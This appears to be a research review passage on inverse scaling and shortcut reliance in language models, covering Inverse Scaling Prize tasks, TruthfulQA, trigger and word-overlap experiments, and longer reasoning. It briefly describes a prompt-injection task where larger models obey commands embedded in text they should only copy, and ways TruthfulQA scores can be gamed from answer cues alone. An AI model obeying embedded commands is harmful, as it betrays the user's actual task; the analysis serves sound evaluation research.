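If a model does neither the real task (t = 0) nor the distractor task (d = 0), its accuracy is 50%. Accuracy falls to 25% if d rises to 0.6 while t is only 0.1, and climbs to 92.5% if t later reaches 0.9 and d drops to 0.05. On this account, a model with accuracy below 50% does the distractor task more often than the real one, even if it scores higher than the next smaller model.

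Hindsight Neglect asks whether someone was right to take a bet. The prompt first gives ten solved examples. In all ten, people won the bets that were worth taking and lost the ones that were not, so two rules fit the examples: judge a bet by its expected value, or judge it by how it turned out. In one test question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he wins. The expected value is

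0.94 × (−$50) + 0.06 × $5 = −$47.00 + $0.30 = −$46.70,

so David made the wrong decision and got lucky. Small models did about as well as guessing, but from around 10^22 training operations, models increasingly gave the answer that matched the lucky outcome. In this task the prompt itself plants the shortcut, which agrees with all ten examples and conflicts with every test question.

Accuracy can also fall as a model of fixed size trains on more text. McKenzie and colleagues tested Anthropic models at different points in their training and found this decline on Hindsight Neglect and NeQA at every model size they tried.

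### Results from still larger models

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest has 540 billion parameters and took about five times as much computation to train as any model in the original contest. With PaLM, four tasks still showed inverse scaling, six were U-shaped and one improved steadily. The table gives accuracy in percent for ten of the tasks. Each is a choice between two options, so guessing would get 50%.

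| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction (repeat a sentence, errors included) | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap (give a famous quote a new ending) | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| Redefine (use a symbol in a new sense) | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
| Modus Tollens (judge a valid deduction) | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
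| NeQA (answer a negated question) | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs (round to significant figures) | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| Into the Unknown (pick the fact that adds information) | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
| Pattern Match Suppression (break a repeating pattern) | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
| Hindsight Neglect (judge a bet by its expected value) | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
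| Repetitive Algebra (solve an equation after repetitive examples) | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Improving |

The smallest PaLM model was trained on only 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), against 780 billion for the others. The first two models in each row therefore differ in amount of training data as well as in number of parameters.

On the eleventh task, Prompt Injection, a model has to repeat or capitalise sentences without obeying any commands in them, and the last sentence is a command. The measure is loss, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the right continuation. In many of the contest's model series, loss fell until about 10^21 training operations, as models learned to copy the sentences, and then rose as they began to obey the command. The larger models probably failed because they had become better at following instructions. Wei and colleagues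 class PaLM's results as inverse scaling, although loss fell from 2.2 to 1.7 between the two largest PaLM models.

The largest model can still score below the smallest on a task with a U-shaped curve. McKenzie and colleagues object that on three of the six U-shaped tasks, Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA, larger PaLM models still did worse than small ones. The table shows the same for Modus Tollens, though the smallest model may simply have been answering "Yes" on that task. On NeQA, the largest model got only 11 fewer questions right than the smallest out of 300, which could be chance, but both scored below 50%. The largest model scored clearly higher than the smallest only on Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect.

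Wei and colleagues suggest that distractor tasks explain the U-shape, and they name a possible distractor for each of the eleven tasks. In Memo Trap, the distractor is repeating the famous quote. They call the idea speculative and did not test it. It is hard to refute, because we can nearly always think of an easier task that would produce a model's wrong answers once we have seen them. McKenzie and colleagues find recovery easiest to explain where the cause was a distractor or misleading examples, since a capable enough model could work out the real task. Both tasks with misleading examples ended near 90%, but only two of the four tasks they attribute to distractors turned clearly upward.

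The prompt sometimes mattered as much as size. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example with its reasoning written out, the largest PaLM model's accuracy on NeQA rose from 40% to 89%. The same example without the reasoning brought it to 62%. On Modus Tollens, all four models got nearly everything right with written-out reasoning. So the largest model could handle negation fairly well, but did not by default. On Sig Figs, however, adding reasoning to the example cut the largest model's accuracy from 73% to 33%.

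GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, did very well on Modus Tollens, Into the Unknown and Repetitive Algebra, but had mixed results on Pattern Match Suppression. On Memo Trap, it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. On Hindsight Neglect, OpenAI reported that accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% with GPT-4. McKenzie and colleagues are unsure whether GPT-4 belongs to the same series as the earlier models. If it does not, changes other than scale may explain part of the jump.

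A search of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no rerun of the eleven tasks on current models. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still illustrates inverse scaling with the 2023 curves for Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. Whether today's best models would fail any of these tasks is therefore an open question, though testing them would cost little.

### From falling scores to shortcut reliance

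A score well below chance is good evidence that a model follows some wrong rule. On several of these tasks, larger models followed such a rule more often than smaller ones, at least up to a certain size. This supports premise 3 of the argument about scale, that larger models use shortcuts more. But some of the increase occurs only because the smallest models could not use the shortcut. A model has to be able to read a multiple-choice question before it can wrongly choose "dog" by missing the "not", and the same ability lets it choose "dog" correctly when the question has no "not".

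The prize tasks mostly measure only accuracy on conflicting items, but the gap between agreeing and conflicting items can widen even while accuracy on both rises. McKenzie and colleagues cite an earlier test of Codex, an OpenAI model that continues computer code. Larger versions wrote correct code more often, even when the prompt contained subtle bugs, but the difference in accuracy between prompts with and without bugs grew with size. This result would not have qualified for a contest that required falling scores, but it is closer to what premise 3 requires, because the models improved overall while the misleading cue reduced their accuracy by a larger amount.

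We cannot estimate from the contest how common such failures are, because entrants searched for questions that larger models would get wrong and the organisers kept the clearest cases.

It also has no bearing on premise 4, that developers train or select models for a high score, because nobody was trying to make models do well on these tasks. McKenzie and colleagues compare inverse scaling to over-optimising a proxy, but their proxy is text prediction in pretraining, which kept improving with scale while performance on these tasks fell. Later training did not always reverse the decline. On Resisting Correction, the decline was steeper in some OpenAI and Anthropic models that had been trained further to make them more helpful.

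### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) used the term "inverse scaling" in *TruthfulQA*, before the contest. Their benchmark has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. They reasoned that a model trained to predict text from the web should repeat popular falsehoods more often as it gets better at prediction. In the openly available GPT-Neo/J series, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The largest GPT-3 did best when given a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, with true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

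The scoring favored small models, because it counted answers such as "No comment" as true and larger models gave more informative answers. But this can't be the whole explanation, since larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where a model can't avoid the question. On that version, the GPT-Neo/J model with 6 billion parameters was 12% less truthful than the one with 125 million.

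The way Lin and colleagues chose questions was also bound to lower the largest GPT-3's score. They tried out draft questions on that model and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380. However, GPT-Neo/J, which was not used to choose the questions, showed a similar decline with size.

Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models were more truthful on these versions. If the shortcut is to repeat what people commonly write, the edited questions are roughly agreeing items and the originals are conflicting ones. The gap in truthfulness between the two sets grew with scale. This is perhaps the best evidence for premise 3 among the older results in this section, because it covers both kinds of item.

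The trend later reversed. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, report that the most capable models now often score highest. Scores also seem to rise with scale among base models, which have had only pretraining. Chat models score substantially higher than base models of similar general ability, so later training probably accounts for much of the progress.

Many of these newer scores come from showing a model all the answer options at once, which allows other shortcuts. Some of the wrong options in the original version paraphrase one another, so a model can beat chance by avoiding them. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) calculated that simple rules could in theory reach 79.6% with the question hidden.

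In response, Evans and colleagues made a version with one right and one wrong answer per question. Nearly all the models they tested did better on it than on the original, which they took as a sign that the extra options had given few clues to the answer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because guessing gets 50% with two options and much less with the original's longer lists. Models' scores on the two versions were also closely correlated, as we would expect if picking the odd one out had helped little, though general ability would produce some correlation anyway.

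The two-option version of TruthfulQA also has shortcuts. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the right answer without seeing the question, and it was right 83% of the time. One possible cue is an opening negation, which appears in 25% of the true answers and 6% of the false ones, according to *judging by the cover*, an analysis of TruthfulQA's wording. Chandak and colleagues point out that a model that can see the question does not have to use such cues. The reversal on TruthfulQA is probably real, but multiple-choice scores are a poor measure of its size.

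### Inverse scaling on ordinary benchmarks

Ordinary benchmarks give a better idea of how common inverse scaling is, because they were not designed to make large models fail. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested 19 image-reading models from four families on eight standard benchmarks. They divided the benchmarks by topic or type of question and compared models within each family. They counted a comparison as inverse scaling if the smaller model got at least five more questions right than the larger one.

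The larger model did worse in 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%). Between the smallest and largest models of a family, this happened in only 9 of 666 comparisons, excluding the one family with just two sizes. Most of the drops therefore occur between particular sizes, while scores rise overall as models get larger.

Some of the drops are large. On a set of jigsaw puzzles, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters got 84% right and one with 30 billion got 60%. Parameter count may not be the cause, because the larger model uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time, and models in one family can also differ in their training data and in how they process images.

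Saxena and colleagues warn that they used the same data to select the 375 cases and to measure them. Of these cases, 133 pass the usual 5% significance test before any correction, but chance could produce that many in more than ten thousand comparisons. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the jigsaw result, where only the smaller model was right on 45 questions and only the larger one was right on 9.

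Selection is a bigger problem in a study of text models. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), small models did better than large ones, averaging 66.1% accuracy compared with 41.5%. Hakim attributes this to large models writing too much and introducing errors as they elaborate.

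To test this, Hakim gave seven of the models the 115 problems again and asked for brief answers. The larger models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the smaller models' accuracy fell by 3.1 points. The larger models overtook the smaller ones on the selected problems from two benchmarks, one of school mathematics and one of science and technical subjects.

A problem counted as inverse scaling if the small models' average accuracy on it was more than 5 points higher than the large models'. Every selected problem therefore had to show a gap in favour of small models, and chance alone can produce many such gaps. Suppose ten small models each have a 65% chance of solving any given problem and eleven large models each have an 80% chance, with all outcomes independent. Although the large models are better at every problem, about 18% of problems would meet the criterion, with the small models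 ahead by an average of 13 points on those problems.

The observed gap of 24.6 points is larger than that, so some of it may be real. But related models tend to fail on the same problems, which makes large chance gaps more likely. Hakim's text gives the group sizes as ten and eleven, but the list of models has 19 with at most 10 billion parameters and only four with at least 70 billion, all versions of Meta's Llama. An appendix also gives different accuracies for the two groups on the 115 problems, 78.9% and 49.5%.

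The brevity experiment has the same weakness, because it used only problems on which large models had already done badly. Some of those results were probably bad luck, so the large models' accuracy would probably have improved somewhat with any new prompt. Hakim also chose the larger models for this experiment partly because they showed the effect strongly. However, luck should also have raised the small models' initial scores, and those fell by only 3 points, so the brief prompts probably had some effect.

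The brief prompts may have helped by changing the format of the answers. For multiple-choice questions, the standard prompt ended with "Answer:", while the brief one asked for a letter and one sentence of explanation. The grading program marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find a letter, and answers were limited to 512 tokens. A large model that explained the right answer without giving its letter, or ran out of space, would be marked wrong with the standard prompt but could be marked right with the brief one. The gap shrank most on ARC-Easy, a set of easy science questions, from 71.4 points to 18.8. Hakim checked 200 random responses and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly, but any errors that affected mainly large models would be concentrated in the 115 selected problems.

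Using half of the models to select the problems and the other half to measure the gap would remove most of the selection effect. Testing the brief prompts on the other 1,370 problems would show whether the prompts help large models in general or only on problems those models had already failed.

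## Measuring shortcut reliance in models of different sizes

Accuracy on conflicting items alone can be misleading, because a larger model can do worse on them without relying more on the shortcut. Suppose a small model gets 80% of agreeing items and 70% of conflicting items right. If a larger model gets 70% and 60%, it scores 10 points lower on both, and the shortcut does not explain the drop. If it gets 98% and 75% instead, it does better on both, but the gap between them grows from 10 points to 23.

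### Ways of measuring reliance

Subtracting accuracy on conflicting items from accuracy on agreeing items measures shortcut reliance best when the items are otherwise identical. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, come close to this by asking the same exam questions twice, once after documents that support the right answer and once after documents that support a wrong one. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Training with relevant rather than irrelevant documents in the prompt widened the accuracy gap across these sizes, so training can change a model's shortcut reliance even when its size stays the same.

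When nobody can say exactly what the shortcut is, a second model can help find the conflicting items. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied models that judge answers to questions about images. For each one, they trained a matching model without the images. On data from new sources, the full models were on average 39.5 points more accurate on items the matching model got right than on items it got wrong. Some of that gap may arise because the items it got wrong are harder, as with the similar split that Gururangan and colleagues made for language inference.

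Many studies report only the drop from ordinary items to conflicting ones, which is hard to compare between models of different skill. Suppose a model gets a share *a* of ordinary items right. On conflicting items, it follows the shortcut a share *f* of the time, always wrongly, and otherwise does as well as usual. Then

accuracy on conflicting items = a(1 − f), so drop = a · f.

If f is 0.3, the accuracy of a model that scores 96% drops by 29 points, while that of a model that guesses between two options drops by 15. The better model appears to rely on the shortcut almost twice as much, although both follow it equally often. Dividing the drop by *a* removes this effect. This correction doesn't help when a model performs at chance because it can't use the prompt at all. Its accuracy may not drop, because it can't pick up the shortcut either.

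Counting how often a model gives the shortcut's answer has the opposite bias. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) added notes to multiple-choice questions attributing a wrong answer to a source such as an expert or a majority. GPT-5.4 chose that answer 21.4% of the time and a Claude model 20.8%, but they would have made some of those errors anyway. Among questions that each model had answered correctly without a note, the rates were 10.1% for GPT-5.4 and 14.2% for Claude, which reverses their order. Small models make more errors even without a note, so the uncorrected count makes them look more suggestible than they are.

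A model that always gives the same answer can also appear to use a shortcut. In HANS, the word-overlap rule always predicts "entailment". A model that answers "entailment" to everything therefore gets 100% on agreeing items and 0% on conflicting ones, which is the highest possible reliance, without comparing any words. To detect this, we need its results on items where the rule does not apply.

### A trigger in the prompt

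The best-known claim that larger models rely more on shortcuts comes from Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*. They gave models prompts with four labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. To the end of every example that had one particular label, they added a trigger, such as a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same trigger to test reviews with the other label. A model that judged the reviews by their content would ignore the trigger.

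They also tested the trigger in only the prompt and in only the test reviews. Accuracy changed by only a few points in each case, so most of the drop came from the link between trigger and label rather than from the added text being odd. The table averages their results over three sets of film and product reviews.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Drop with trigger word (points) | Drop with trigger sentence (points) |
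|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-base | 51.1 | 1.0 | 18.3 |
| GPT2-large | 62.3 | 33.7 | 50.2 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 87.8 | 9.9 | 29.7 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 85.3 | 6.1 | 34.4 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 90.0 | 8.8 | 31.0 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 93.3 | 20.2 | 33.2 |

Tang and colleagues cite the two GPT2 models as their main example of reliance growing with size, because the trigger word caused an average drop of 1.04 points in GPT2-base and 33.71 points in the larger model. But GPT2-base scored between 50% and 52% on all three datasets, so it couldn't do the task even without the trigger. On a fourth dataset, of offensive language, both models called every post offensive, and the researchers left those results out. GPT2-base was still susceptible to triggers, since the trigger sentence cut its accuracy on the product reviews from 52.4% to 9.9%.

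The four OPT models, which Meta released in 2022, make a fairer comparison because all of them could do the task. The trigger word reduced accuracy much more in the largest model than in the others, but there was no trend among the other three. The trigger sentence reduced accuracy about equally in all four, and on the product reviews the largest model had the smallest drop, 34.6 points compared with 49 to 59 for the others. Dividing the drops by ordinary accuracy doesn't change these patterns. GPT2-large is smaller than any of the OPT models, yet its average drops were larger than theirs.

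Tang and colleagues report that shortcut reliance also grows with model size in information extraction, where a model has to copy a detail such as a film director's name out of a text, but their OPT figures show the opposite. The drop in score with a trigger word shrank from 15.6 points in the smallest model to 6.6 in the largest on film questions, and from 7.5 to 2.9 on flight questions. The evidence for growing reliance is therefore mainly two jumps in tests with a trigger word, one between two GPT2 models and one at the largest OPT model.

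### Word overlap in LLaMA2

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found a much steeper trend. They tested Meta's LLaMA2-Chat models on HANS, using its word-overlap rule and two narrower ones. The subsequence rule applies when the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the first sentence, as in "The judge knew the lawyer thanked the actor" followed by "The judge knew the lawyer". The constituent rule applies when the hypothesis is a complete clause or phrase from the first sentence, as in "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" followed by "The student waited".

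With three solved examples in the prompt, the models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters got 75.3%, 48.5% and 3.6% of the conflicting word-overlap items right. On agreeing items they got 66.5%, 97.5% and 100%. Reliance, the agreeing score minus the conflicting score, rose from −9 points to 49 and then 96. The largest model's balanced accuracy was 52%, compared with 71% for the smallest.

The result depends heavily on the prompt. The next table gives reliance averaged over the three rules, in points.

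| Prompt | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 33 | 82 | 26 |
| Three solved examples | 3 | 68 | 97 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no examples | 25 | −2 | 25 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, with examples | 33 | 25 | 22 |

Reliance rose steadily with size only when the prompt contained examples and the model answered without reasoning. Without examples, accuracy on conflicting word-overlap items stayed between 40% and 42% across model sizes, but on the other two rules the middle model did far worse than the smallest and largest. Reasoning removed the trend on average, but with reasoning and examples, reliance on the constituent rule still rose from 22 points in the smallest model to 41 in the largest.

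The 70-billion-parameter model did give answers other than "entailment" when the sentences were ordinary. Yuan and colleagues also tested it on 3,000 ordinary MultiNLI pairs, with the three labels equally common, and it got 57.8% right. Always answering "entailment" would have got 33%. Even if the model got every entailment right, it must have been right on at least 37% of the other pairs, compared with 2–4% of the conflicting HANS items. ChatGLM3-6B scored 35.6% on the ordinary pairs. On HANS, it scored exactly 100% on the agreeing items and 0% on the conflicting ones, which is what a constant answer of "entailment" would produce.

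This makes it unlikely that the 70-billion-parameter model always gives the same answer, but word overlap is not necessarily why it answers "entailment" on HANS. The dataset consists of short template sentences about people such as judges and lawyers, and something else about these sentences might prompt that answer. Testing the model on template sentences whose hypotheses use words that are not in the premises would help determine whether overlap is the cause.

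The choice of examples may also matter a great deal. With the three examples from MultiNLI, GPT-3.5 got 38.7% of the conflicting word-overlap items right, down from 83.8% with no examples. When Yuan and colleagues took the examples from the shortcut datasets, it got 90.3%. They report this check only for GPT-3.5, so we don't know whether better examples would also have helped the largest LLaMA2 model.

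GPT-4, probably the most capable model in the comparison, got 99.3% of the conflicting word-overlap items and 96.7% of the agreeing ones right when given the MultiNLI examples. OpenAI has not published its size, so it can't be compared with the other models by size, but high capability clearly doesn't require heavy reliance on this shortcut. Without examples, neither the 8-billion-parameter nor the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's later LLaMA3 relied on word overlap, but reliance on the subsequence rule rose from 40 points in the smaller model to 60 in the larger, and reliance on the constituent rule rose from 39 to 73.

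### Shortcuts planted in the training data

Both of those studies tested models without training them on the task. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, fine-tuned models on data with planted shortcuts and then reversed the shortcuts in a second test set. In one experiment, they inserted the word "honestly" into a larger share of reviews as the star rating rose, from none of the one-star reviews to all of the five-star ones. Other shortcuts were subtler, such as formal language for high ratings and casual language for low ones.

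Across 12 such tests, the average gap in macro F1 between the normal and reversed test sets was 0.33 for BERT, 0.11 for Llama2-7B and 0.16 for Llama2-13B. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives every class equal weight. The Llama models are far larger than BERT and relied on the shortcuts much less. Llama2-13B seems to have done worse than Llama2-7B, but mostly because of the "honestly" test on restaurant and shop reviews, where its gap was 0.56 but not statistically significant. Without that test, the two averages are 0.13 and 0.12. Llama3-8B, which had more and better training data than Llama2-7B, averaged 0.15, so better pretraining didn't clearly help either.

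*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compares the three Tülu3 models, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and were fine-tuned on the same examples. Those examples contain accidental correlations. For instance, answers in Malay and Indonesian tend to be short, and the models learned to answer briefly in those languages. All three models picked up such patterns, and the smallest did so most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size.

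The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) concludes that larger models are more prone to exploiting shortcuts. These two studies don't support that conclusion for shortcuts that models learn during fine-tuning. There is support for it when the shortcuts are in prompts, but it depends on the model, the trigger and the wording.

### When following the pattern is the skill

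The strongest objection to the trigger experiments is that using a pattern in the prompt is itself a skill. People put solved examples in a prompt so that the model will work out what they want, and the model's ability to do this is called in-context learning. If every example ending in a certain word is labeled "negative", a model that relies on that word to choose a label may be doing what its users normally want.

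Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran a similar experiment but treated the same behaviour as an achievement. They swapped the labels in the examples, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative" and vice versa, but scored the answers against the true labels. Small models mostly ignored the swap, while large ones tended to follow it. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal examples to 22.5% when all the labels were swapped. A model that followed the swapped examples perfectly would have scored 0%. They describe this as an ability that emerges with scale, because a large model can set aside what it learned in pretraining when the prompt contradicts it.

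Some of the same researchers later strengthened this ability by fine-tuning models on examples whose labels were arbitrary symbols (*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, 2023). The models became much better at following swapped labels, although the training contained none. The researchers counted the swapped labels as correct, so a model that always followed them would score 100%. A large model that copies the pattern in its prompt would therefore do very well on this test but appear easily misled on the trigger test.

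The analogy is imperfect, though. When all the labels are swapped, the ordinary meaning of "positive" and "negative" fits none of the examples, so it is reasonable to abandon it. In the trigger experiments, both rules fit every example, and the label words suggest that the task is to judge sentiment. When the two rules conflict, people would nearly always go by the content of the review. Tang and colleagues also tried prompts in which only one of the eight examples contained the trigger, and accuracy fell even more than when four did. One example is poor evidence that the trigger determines the label, so it is hard to call this good learning from examples.

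The objection works better as an explanation of why reliance might grow with size. A model has to find a pattern in a prompt before the pattern can mislead it. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models matched swapped labels on 52–53% of sentiment questions, about the rate expected from guessing between two labels. The swap had disrupted their usual answers, but they had not learned the new rule. If larger models do better with useful examples and worse with misleading ones, both changes may come from an improved ability to find patterns.

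The objection doesn't apply in the same way to the HANS results, because the prompt's three examples were not designed to teach word overlap. Song and colleagues distinguish between shortcuts a model picks up from the prompt and preferences it already has. But the distinction is unclear in practice, since adding those three examples greatly increased the largest LLaMA2 model's reliance on word overlap.

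One way to answer the objection is to test whether a model can tell when it should follow the examples. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 3,500 questions in subjects such as physics and history. Each prompt contains a false rule, worked examples that all follow it, and cues that the rule is, for example, somebody's personal theory. The question asks about the real world, so the textbook answer is correct.

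They gave these questions to Qwen3 base models. From 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, the score on a separate test of useful in-context learning rose from 44.85% to 72.25%. Among answers to the misleading prompts that matched either the textbook or the false rule, the share matching the textbook fell from 27.58% to 24.12%. This 3.5-point fall is small beside the 27-point gain on the other test, and even the smallest model followed the false rule in most of these answers. Greater size therefore made the models only slightly more susceptible to the misleading prompts.

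Current models vary widely on the same questions. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the textbook answer 55.08% of the time, Kimi K3 44.78% and Gemini 3.5 Flash only 13.56%. Some of these failures are debatable, because the prompts never tell the model to ignore the examples, and a user who supplies several might want an answer that matches them. Li and colleagues also trained models on a mix of examples to follow and examples to ignore. Across four models, this raised the score for useful in-context learning by an average of 5.84% and the share of textbook answers by 9.20%, so learning to resist misleading prompts need not make a model worse at using helpful ones.

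### Other comparisons by size in recent models

Most of the newer evidence comes from experiments in which a prompt contains a hint or an error. These experiments only approximate benchmark shortcuts, since the experimenters added the misleading material themselves, but they show whether the trends in older models continue.

*Lie to Me* (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models questions with hints pointing to a particular answer. The hints changed 26.3% of OLMo-3-7B's answers and 34.0% of OLMo-3.1-32B's. Reliance on hints appears to grow with size here, though the two models also come from different versions. Across developers, size predicts little. Qwen3.5-27B had the highest rate, 44.6%, while the far larger DeepSeek-R1 had 41.2%. These rates also include questions that a model would have got wrong without the hint.

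Whether larger models rely more or less on shortcuts can depend on the kind of cue. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested agents that operate software through its screen. Smaller models were more easily swayed by preselected options, while larger flagship models were more easily swayed by cues about other people's choices. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and it covers only six models, so it is more a suggestion for further tests than a result.

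Two experiments altered the written reasoning that a model was using to reach its answer. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026), larger Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models followed an altered step more often. Among ten Qwen3 models, the rise was steepest at around 1 billion parameters and then levelled off. No model corrected the altered step more than 6% of the time. But *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) found that larger models resisted errors in their reasoning better. A tenfold increase in parameters went with a rise of 0.194 in the robustness score for arithmetic errors, and only 0.026 for reasoning altered to flatter a user's opinion. On the same scale, most models scored above 0.9 for some other kinds of disturbance.

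The difference may depend on whether the model could have checked the step. In the first experiment, even the largest models scored near chance on all but the shortest problems when they couldn't use the written steps, so they had no independent answer to compare with an altered one. But a more skilled model can notice an arithmetic error. The levelling-off suggests that much of the growth in reliance occurs in small models that are only just becoming able to use their written reasoning.

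### More thinking time

Developers can also let a model use more computation per question by having it write out more reasoning. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, a little reasoning helped the largest LLaMA2 model rely less on word overlap. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of much longer reasoning on reasoning models from that year.

They varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. They asked the model for a certain amount of reasoning, and they also took five answers to each question and compared the shortest with the longest. The first method gives better evidence of cause and effect, because in the second a model may write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong.

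One task was to predict students' grades from details such as hours of study, sleep and stress. In the real data, grades had a correlation of 0.73 with study hours and about −0.10 with sleep. When Claude Opus 4 answered without extended reasoning, its predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with study hours and 0.30 with sleep. With the longest reasoning, the correlation with study hours fell to 0.22 and the correlation with sleep rose to 0.57, a plausible pattern that the data didn't support. The predictions' correlation with the actual grades fell from 0.30 to 0.14.

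Relying on sleep lowered the score because sleep predicted grades poorly from the start, so this isn't quite a benchmark shortcut. When the researchers asked for longer reasoning, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse, but Qwen3-32B improved and several others showed no clear trend. When they compared naturally short and long answers, most results were flat or noisy.

Solved examples largely fixed the problem. When the prompt included 16 students and their grades, Claude Opus 4's predictions had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 with study hours at every length of reasoning, and almost none with sleep. These examples came from the real data and steered the model away from a misleading feature. In the LLaMA2 experiment, by contrast, the examples had led the largest model to use one.

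In another task, which comes closer to a benchmark shortcut, Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that resemble famous puzzles. One describes a room of n people with a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and the model must say how many rooms there are. The answer is one. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were wrong more often when they reasoned for longer, because they recognised the puzzle and tried to apply its well-known solution. OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added irrelevant sentences, apparently because these made the puzzle harder to recognise. Recognising a familiar problem and recalling its method would give the right answer on many ordinary tests, so a benchmark could well reward the rule these models followed.

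Gema and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on several standard sets of arithmetic problems. Tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize also showed little decline, although larger models had done worse on them. A failure that grows with model size need not grow with reasoning length, so the two effects require separate experiments.

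## Why a larger model may rely on a shortcut more, or less

Increasing a model's size can make it rely on a shortcut less or more. A larger model can learn a more complex rule, so it may no longer need the shortcut. It can also memorise more of its training examples, so it can keep the shortcut and learn the exceptions one by one. Which happens depends on the training data and what the model has already learned.

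### Simplicity bias

When several rules fit the training data, neural networks tend to learn the simplest one. Some researchers use this tendency, called simplicity bias, to explain why networks do well on new data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studies its drawbacks. It gives the example of telling white swans from bears, where colour is a simple rule that fails on polar bears and shape is a complex rule that almost never fails.

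To define "simple" precisely, they built artificial data in which each example is a list of 50 numbers and belongs to one of two classes. A single cut through the range of the first number separates the classes with 95% accuracy. Each of the other numbers can separate them perfectly, but the classes alternate in seven bands across its range, so a rule based on one of these numbers needs six cuts.

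Shah and colleagues trained networks of six sizes, with one or two hidden layers of 100 to 300 units. All six scored about 95% on new data. Shuffling the first number between examples cut accuracy to 50%, while shuffling all the others made no difference. The networks reached 100% when the first number was missing from the data, so they were able to learn the banded numbers. With the first number included, they scored 98% or more on their training data. The simple rule can reach only 95%, so they must have memorised many of its exceptions.

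The same thing happened with much larger networks and real images. Each picture had a handwritten digit above a photo of a car or a truck, always 0 for cars and 1 for trucks. Standard image networks such as ResNet50 used only the digit, although one of them could classify the photos alone with 95.4% accuracy. Because the digit always matched the vehicle, nothing in training penalised the networks for ignoring the photos.

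### Predictive features and available features

A feature's predictivity is how often it gives the right label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied the two separately in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. Their artificial data had a core feature that gave the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that did so less often. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its size in the input.

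When the shortcut was amplified enough, networks relied more on it than on the core feature, even though the shortcut was less predictive. In one test, the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong as the core feature, and networks with more layers relied on it more. Linear networks showed little of this bias.

For a very wide network with one nonlinear hidden layer, Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

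a · μ,

where *a* is the feature's strength in the input and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. The weaker predictor therefore wins once it is more than 1.28/1.04 = 1.24 times as strong. The derivation simplifies a good deal, so the threshold for a real network could be quite different.

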